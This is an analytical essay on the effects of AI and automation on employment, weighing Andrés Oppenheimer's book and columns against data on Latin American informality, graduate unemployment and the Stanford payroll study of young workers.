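Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, argues in *Why AI May Be Better for Latin America Than You Think* that the outlook is better than many had assumed. He recalls the earlier consensus that automation would replace workers with middling skills, who would then compete for low-skilled jobs and drive down the pay for those jobs. He cites an International Monetary Fund report as a sign that Latin America may lose less, though he adds that the region is poorly prepared. In January 2024, the IMF estimated that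 about 60 percent of jobs in rich countries were in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 40 percent in emerging economies. Poorer countries have fewer jobs in offices and more on farms, on building sites and at market stalls.

Low wages also slow adoption. Bain's measure of what a robot costs is a ratio:

cost in years of salary = price of the robot ÷ one worker's annual salary

A 60,000-dollar robot would cost 1.5 years of salary for a worker who earns 40,000 dollars a year, but 7.5 years for one who earns 8,000. At the lower wage, a sensible factory owner would keep the worker. The fall in robot prices that alarmed Oppenheimer therefore matters much less in a Honduran workshop than in a German one. Low wages protect workers less against generative AI, since a subscription may cost only a few hundred dollars a year.

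About half of the region's workers have informal jobs, meaning jobs without a contract or social insurance. A street vendor, for example, has no employer who could install software. Oppenheimer made a similar point about banks when he told Americas Quarterly that branches would close more slowly in Latin America because fewer people there have accounts. But his book quotes a World Bank and Citi projection that suggests the opposite, with Latin America losing 45 percent of its branches by 2025, a larger share than the United States.

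Informal work can also hide the damage. Few people in Lima or Guatemala City can afford to be unemployed for long, so a dismissed clerk starts driving a taxi or selling food. The unemployment rate hardly moves, but the clerk earns less and loses a pension. Measuring automation's effect on jobs in Latin America therefore requires data on pay and contracts as well as unemployment.

Low exposure to AI can also keep workers from benefiting from it. Paweł Gmyrek, Hernan Winkler and Santiago Garganta, in *Buffer or Bottleneck?* (2024), estimated that generative AI could fully automate 2 to 5 percent of jobs in the region and raise productivity in another 8 to 14 percent. But nearly half of the workers who stood to gain lacked the digital access they would need, such as a computer at work. On these figures, more workers could miss out on productivity gains than could lose their jobs to automation.

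### Too much automation or too little?

Oppenheimer fears that machines will take Latin Americans' jobs, but he also complains that Latin America has too few machines. Both concerns can be valid in an industry that competes abroad. For example, if a Colombian call centre that answers calls for an American airline adopts AI, it will need fewer agents for that contract. If it doesn't, the airline may move the contract to a rival that uses AI or buy the software directly, and then all the agents will lose their jobs. A Mexican car-parts factory faces the same problem.

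This argument doesn't apply to a barber, a primary school or a town hall, which have no foreign competitor. When they are slow to automate, they keep their staff, but the country's productivity is lower. Oppenheimer's column treats the whole economy as if it worked like the call centre. It therefore overstates the threat to jobs from too little AI, though the threat to growth is real in either case.

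A business essay published by Les Rencontres Économiques, a French economics forum, links the two fears: executives who dread mass layoffs put off AI, fall behind, and then have to automate in a hurry and dismiss hundreds at once, whereas gradual adoption would have left time for retraining. This is plausible for a single firm, but the essay gives no example. It also repeats a 2024 estimate that AI could affect 28 percent of Latin American jobs, about 84 million, within a year. The estimate measured exposure to AI and did not forecast layoffs, so unemployment of about 6 percent in 2025, low for the region, does not refute it.

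### What he told workers to do

Oppenheimer told Americas Quarterly that, whatever our jobs, "we all need a plan B." He gave the example of a car-park attendant whose employer replaces her with a payment machine overnight, leaving her 24 hours to reinvent herself. He wanted people to prepare earlier by studying throughout their lives and combining fields. He thought a dermatologist should learn statistics and perhaps some robotics, because software will examine moles. A cardiologist who also trained as an engineer could design pacemakers for individual patients and print them.

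His final chapter lists fields with a future. They include:

- health assistants, teachers and spiritual counsellors;
- data analysts, programmers, cybersecurity staff and robot technicians;
- sales advisers and specialists in renewable energy;
- artists, athletes, designers and makers of commercial content.

The caring and teaching jobs have held up well because they depend on being physically present with people. Design and content creation have not been safe choices, since generative AI produces the same kind of work. Computing is harder to judge. Enrolment in US computing courses has been falling since autumn 2025, more steeply at graduate than at undergraduate level, while overall undergraduate enrolment has risen slightly.

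The decline suggests that students no longer trust this part of the list, but they may be wrong. Enrolment follows expectations and headlines. It also fell sharply in US computing courses after the dot-com crash of 2000, and those who studied anyway graduated into a recovering market with few competitors. Visa restrictions probably contributed to the larger fall in graduate programmes, which depend heavily on foreign students. In August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics still projected that the number of data scientists would grow by about a third by 2034, while the number of computer programmers, who mainly write and test code to others' designs, would shrink by 6 percent. Oppenheimer grouped analysts with programmers, but demand for the two may well differ.

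He also passed on a rule that Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, offered half in jest: if you can easily explain your job, a machine can do it, and if you can't, you are safe. This was good advice when programmers had to write down every step, but software can now learn from examples instead. Nobody can state all the rules for translating a newspaper column well, yet Google Translate learned to do it from millions of translated sentences, and Oppenheimer's own translators lost the work. Cleaning hotel rooms is easy to explain, but people still do nearly all of it. A better test today is whether the work happens on a screen and leaves a large record of examples from which software could learn.

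The advice to keep learning is sound, but it leaves the burden on workers, including those like the car-park attendant who most need a plan B and have little time or money to make one. *Voices of change* found that people in the five countries mostly arranged their own training, which favoured those who already had education and digital skills. Women and others who face barriers at work gained less from it.

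### What he told governments to do

Oppenheimer's advice to governments begins with education. In the United States, 52 percent of people over 25 have a degree, compared with 22 percent in Brazil and Mexico. If AI mainly helps skilled workers, as the economists Jung and Katz argue, a country with few graduates will gain little from it. They admit that education is a slow remedy. A child who starts school now won't finish university until the 2040s.

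Technology institutes for small firms could work sooner. More than 95 percent of the region's companies are small or medium-sized, and Katz told Oppenheimer that the main obstacle was their limited capacity to adopt technology, more than a shortage of data centres. Institutes like those in Germany and Japan would train staff and managers, find uses for AI in a particular industry and help firms reorganise around them.

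This is the best-supported part of his advice. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) reports that about 80 percent of firms in Latin America and the Caribbean already use AI tools, but only 23 percent see an economic benefit and 6 percent a significant one. The IDB's *Will AI Boost Productivity—or Widen Inequality?* (2026) concludes that the gains depend on firms redesigning how they work. A bakery owner with a chatbot on her phone counts as using AI, but she still needs someone to show her how to plan deliveries with it.

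For people who lose their work anyway, the book considers a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Supporters told Oppenheimer that Latin American governments could afford one by ending subsidies for water, electricity and transport, which help the owner of a swimming pool more than a family in poverty. Sceptics such as Brynjolfsson and his colleague Andrew McAfee replied that people need a purpose as well as money, and preferred tax relief for those who work.

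As a compromise, Oppenheimer proposed giving people an income in return for community service. Someone with little schooling might spend five hours a week cleaning a park, and someone with more might tutor a child in mathematics. He built on a Latin American invention, the cash payments that Brazil and Mexico made to poor families who sent their children to school and had them vaccinated. Ferdinando Regalia, an economist at the IDB, did not object in principle, but he feared the bureaucracy and doubted that what suited Finland or Canada would work in Latin America. Oppenheimer thought that the park keeper or the child's family could sign to confirm the hours. He admitted that rich people might pay the family for a signature, but thought this would at least move money to the poor.

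The evidence he had in 2018 was thin. In one London experiment, 13 homeless people each received about 4,500 dollars and 11 had accommodation a year later, but there was no comparison group. Eva Vivalt and colleagues have since run a far better trial, described in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). They gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes 1,000 dollars a month for three years, and compared them with 2,000 who received 50 dollars a month. The first group worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the second, which is a real effect but much smaller than critics predicted. The trial took place in an economy with plenty of jobs, so it can't show how people would live on such a payment if there were none.

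Paying for it would be harder in Latin America than the book suggests. Oppenheimer cites Bill Gates's idea of taxing robots. Under this proposal, if a machine replaces a worker who earned 50,000 dollars and paid tax on it, the machine's owner should pay a similar amount of tax. A government can tax a robot in a factory on its territory. But if a Colombian call centre closes because an American airline now uses American software, Colombia loses the wages and the income tax, and has no robot to tax.

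## Why did he become less optimistic, and does the evidence bear him out?

When his book came out, Oppenheimer believed that technology would eventually create more jobs than it destroyed, as he said it always had. "In the long term, I am a techno-optimist," he told Americas Quarterly. He said the problem would be the short term. His advice to retrain depends on this belief, because retraining helps only if there are jobs to fill.

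In October 2018, a reviewer for Publishers Weekly, the American book-trade magazine, complained that Oppenheimer's book glossed over reasons to doubt his optimism. The reviewer argued that if truck driving disappeared, drivers would have no obvious jobs to move to, and that Oppenheimer played down the disruption that would follow. Trucking has since proved a poor example, because the number of heavy-truck drivers in the United States rose from about 1.8 million in 2018 to over 2 million in 2024. But the objection was fair, because Oppenheimer reported Martin Ford's argument that software threatens office staff in every industry at once and then ended hopefully without answering it. Ford's argument is a good reason to doubt that new jobs will replace lost ones as they have in the past.

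### The column of May 2025

In *AI may cause a college graduate job crisis*, a Miami Herald column of 23 May 2025, Oppenheimer admitted that he had lost some of his optimism after talking to experts in recent months. He had tended to believe the technology industry's mantra that breakthroughs always create more jobs than they destroy, but wrote that he was now "not so sure."

He explained his doubt by comparing Henry Ford's assembly line with the automatic supermarket checkout. The assembly line put carriage makers and stable hands out of work, but whole industries grew up to build roads, bridges, tyres and car parts. When an automatic checkout replaces a cashier, he argued, the job usually just disappears.

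He was most worried about entry-level jobs for graduates, because many consist of repetitive research and number-crunching. He raised the question of job losses with Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist whose work on robots he had cited in the book and who had since shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. Acemoglu did not expect experienced lawyers, accountants, doctors, teachers or journalists to lose their jobs to AI for at least ten years. He thought AI would handle parts of their work, but that much of their knowledge is tacit, learned from practice and hard to write down. A doctor, for example, learns from a patient's body language and how they describe their pain.

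Acemoglu said he was worried about young people. He advised them to become excellent at something specialised, so that their skills would be needed alongside AI, and to stay flexible as the technology changed. This advice is hard for a 22-year-old to follow, because people usually learn specialised skills in the kind of first job he feared would become scarce.

He also blamed a small group of technology leaders for building AI that cuts costs by eliminating jobs, when they could build AI that makes workers more productive. Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson developed this argument in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They say that AI can make people's skills more valuable, above all by creating new tasks for them, but that companies invest too little in that kind of AI.

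Oppenheimer returned to the power of these companies in August 2025, in *Trump's AI plan is good for tech industry*, but he wrote about false news and politics rather than jobs. He feared that Donald Trump's plan to deregulate AI would give companies little reason to control what their chatbots and social networks publish, and that their owners might soften criticism of the president in return. He did not discuss the plan's section on workers, which proposed a government research hub to study AI's effect on employment. His columns listed by the Miami Herald from September 2025 to early March 2026 are mostly about Trump, Venezuela and Cuba, and none has a headline about AI and jobs.

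### Why a checkout cannot settle the argument

The number of people who make a product depends on two things:

jobs = units sold × labour needed per unit

Automation reduces the labour needed for each unit, but it may raise sales by making the product cheaper. Suppose 100 people make a product and a machine halves the labour in each unit. The firm then needs 60 people if the lower price raises sales by 20 percent, and 125 if it raises them by 150 percent. The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly sales respond to price.

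Ford's assembly line cut the time to assemble a chassis from more than 12 hours to about an hour and a half. Like the checkout, it saved labour, but the price of a Model T fell from 850 dollars in 1908 to under 300 dollars by 1923, and yearly output rose from about 10,000 cars to nearly two million. Ford ended up employing far more people, and so did the firms that supplied tyres and built roads.

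Automation can also create jobs in other industries. Customers who pay less for one thing have more to spend on others, and new technology creates tasks that nobody did before. Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2022) that about 60 percent of US workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

Oppenheimer traces the effects of Ford's assembly line through the whole economy over decades, but he considers only the immediate effect of automated checkout on cashiers. The book's comparison of Kodak's workforce with Instagram's is similarly narrow. It leaves out the people who make phones, run mobile networks or sell things through the app, so it could not show a net loss of jobs even if Instagram had ruined Kodak.

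He may still be right about the checkout. Shoppers do the scanning themselves, so the shop saves wages without much gain in efficiency, and slightly cheaper groceries do not make people eat much more. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call such inventions "so-so" technologies, which are good enough to replace workers but not to create much demand elsewhere. But comparing one good machine from the past with a mediocre one from the present does not show that technology as a whole has changed. So-so technologies existed in Henry Ford's time too, and some of today's inventions may prove much better.

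A third case, the telephone exchange, concerns young workers. In the 1920s, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women. The telephone company then installed automatic switches, city by city, and most of those jobs disappeared. *Answering the Call of Automation* (2020), by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, compared cities before and after the change. Young women who reached working age after the switch to automation were as likely to have a job as before, often as secretaries or in restaurants. Women who had already been operators were more likely to be out of work or in lower-paid jobs ten years later. Someone watching only the exchange would have seen jobs disappear, as Oppenheimer did at the checkout, but not the work that young women found elsewhere.

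Success stories can mislead in the same way. A commentary in Fortune (2026) dismissed fears about robots on the grounds that new robots go together with growth in employment. That is often true of the firm that buys them. But in *Competing with Robots* (2020), a study of French manufacturers, Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found that firms with robots grew partly by taking business from rivals, who cut staff, and that employment in the industry as a whole fell.

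The best support for Oppenheimer's doubt comes from studies of the whole economy over long periods. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how fast US workers had lost tasks to machines and gained new ones. Losses and gains roughly balanced in the four decades after 1947, but in the three decades after 1987, losses sped up and gains slowed. This suggests that the industry's mantra was already less reliable before generative AI, though it does not show that technology destroyed more jobs than it created, since total employment still grew.

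### Total employment so far

Generative AI has not yet caused a visible fall in the total number of jobs. El Imparcial's *En 2026 la inteligencia artificial ya complica el acceso de los jóvenes* (2026) reported in July that unemployment across the OECD was still close to its record low, even though AI was making first jobs harder to get. Companies have blamed AI for some layoffs, but according to the commentary in Fortune, many of these were at best based on what companies expected AI to do later. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called the practice "AI washing".

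Acemoglu had predicted a small effect. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he started from an estimate that AI could do or help with about 20 percent of US work, weighted by pay, and assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of that within ten years:

0.20 × 0.23 ≈ 0.046

That is less than 5 percent of all work, which helps to explain why he told Oppenheimer that experienced professionals were safe for a decade. The weak point is the 23 percent, which came from a study of computer vision. A company often has to pay for a custom computer vision system, whereas a law firm can subscribe to a chatbot the same day. AI has also become much cheaper and more capable since he made the estimate. His ten years run until 2035, and low unemployment in 2026 is little evidence of what will happen later in that period.

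### The graduate unemployment figures

The column's main statistics do not support its claim about young people. Oppenheimer wrote that unemployment among US college graduates had risen by 30 percent since September 2022, from 2 to 2.6 percent, while unemployment in the general population had risen by only 18 percent, from 3.4 to 4 percent. Both rates rose by 0.6 percentage points. The graduates' percentage increase is larger only because their rate started lower.

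The graduates in these figures are also of all ages, and most left college long ago. A claim about people starting their careers needs figures for recent graduates, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes for those aged 22 to 27. Their unemployment rate was about 4 percent in late 2022. It reached 5.8 percent in early 2025, the highest since 2021, according to ABC News' *AI risks 'broken' career ladder for college graduates, some experts say* (2025), and was still close to that at the end of the year. These figures support Oppenheimer's case better than the ones he chose, since the rise was well over a percentage point. More than 40 percent of recent graduates were also underemployed, working in jobs that do not usually require a degree, but that share has been around 40 percent for decades.

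Recent graduates had a higher unemployment rate than the general population, which also weakens Oppenheimer's reassurance that a degree matters more than ever because graduates are less likely to be unemployed. His comparison was true of graduates as a whole. The market has since changed, according to a Burning Glass Institute analysis reported in *El mercado laboral de Estados Unidos invierte la ecuación* (Rivera, 2026). Young Americans without a degree had their lowest unemployment rate since before the 2008 financial crisis, while young graduates faced conditions not seen since that crisis and the pandemic. This is no reason to skip college, because young people without degrees may still have a higher unemployment rate than graduates.

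None of these figures shows that AI is the cause. Oppenheimer ruled out a surplus of graduates because full-time enrolment had fallen, but enrolment counts people who will look for work later. Four days after his column, Oxford Economics' *Educated but unemployed, a rising reality for US college grads* (2025) attributed the problem mainly to weaker hiring by technology companies while the supply of labour was growing strongly. The forecasting firm also saw some signs that AI was displacing beginners. Anu Madgavkar of the McKinsey Global Institute told ABC News that the wider economy, including uncertainty over US tariffs, was the more likely cause.

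Oppenheimer also cited a LinkedIn survey of 3,000 executives, writing that 63 percent agreed AI would eventually eliminate the jobs now done by entry-level employees. But Aneesh Raman, the LinkedIn executive who had presented the survey in the New York Times that week, wrote that the 63 percent had agreed to a milder claim, that AI would take on some of the mundane tasks given to such employees. Oppenheimer treated the automation of tasks as the elimination of jobs, as he had with McKinsey's estimate in the book.

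### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

Three months after the column, economists at Stanford University published the first version of a much better test. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended it to June 2026. They used records from ADP, a large payroll company, for a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, and counted the workers of each age in each group.

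Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 percent. The headline result compares the two:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. A year earlier, the gap had been 15 percent. Employment in the exposed jobs itself fell by 11 percent, and the rest of the gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had said in May 2025 that AI could halve entry-level jobs within five years, which would require a much faster decline.

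Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent. Firms mainly hired fewer young people, and there was little sign that they dismissed more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied how people used AI through data on conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude. Young workers lost ground mostly in occupations where users tended to hand whole tasks to the AI. Where people used it more to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. Young workers also did worse in jobs that rely on written, teachable knowledge, while experienced workers did better in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. These patterns are what one would expect from the distinction Acemoglu draws in the column.

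The Stanford economists acknowledge that the comparison does not prove AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations that require similar levels of education. The market for graduates may have weakened for some other reason, and exposed jobs may have suffered because graduates hold so many of them. Or AI may replace what people learn at college, in which case adjusting for education hides part of its effect. Some differences between exposed and other jobs also began before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic.

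But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. It also remains when the economists leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in technology hiring cannot explain all of it. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The ADP sample has too many large firms and too few shops and restaurants, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, trace the difference between the ADP and survey results mainly to education, health care and public administration.

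Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Hardly any employers were using generative AI by then, so it may not be the cause.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied which workers used AI as well as how exposed their occupations were. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than about 1 percent. But their records stop in 2024, and a survey of people with jobs is a poor way to find people who weren't hired.

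Oppenheimer warned early about graduates, and the Stanford study supports his warning better than his own statistics did. He was less careful when he called the same evidence comforting for veteran office workers. Lynn Wu, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told ABC News that the career ladder was breaking. Tacit knowledge may protect experienced lawyers, but they acquired it over years of junior work, including the contract reviews that software now does. A law firm that hires fewer beginners saves money immediately but may be short of experienced lawyers ten years later. It has little reason to train more beginners than it needs, because a rival can hire them away.
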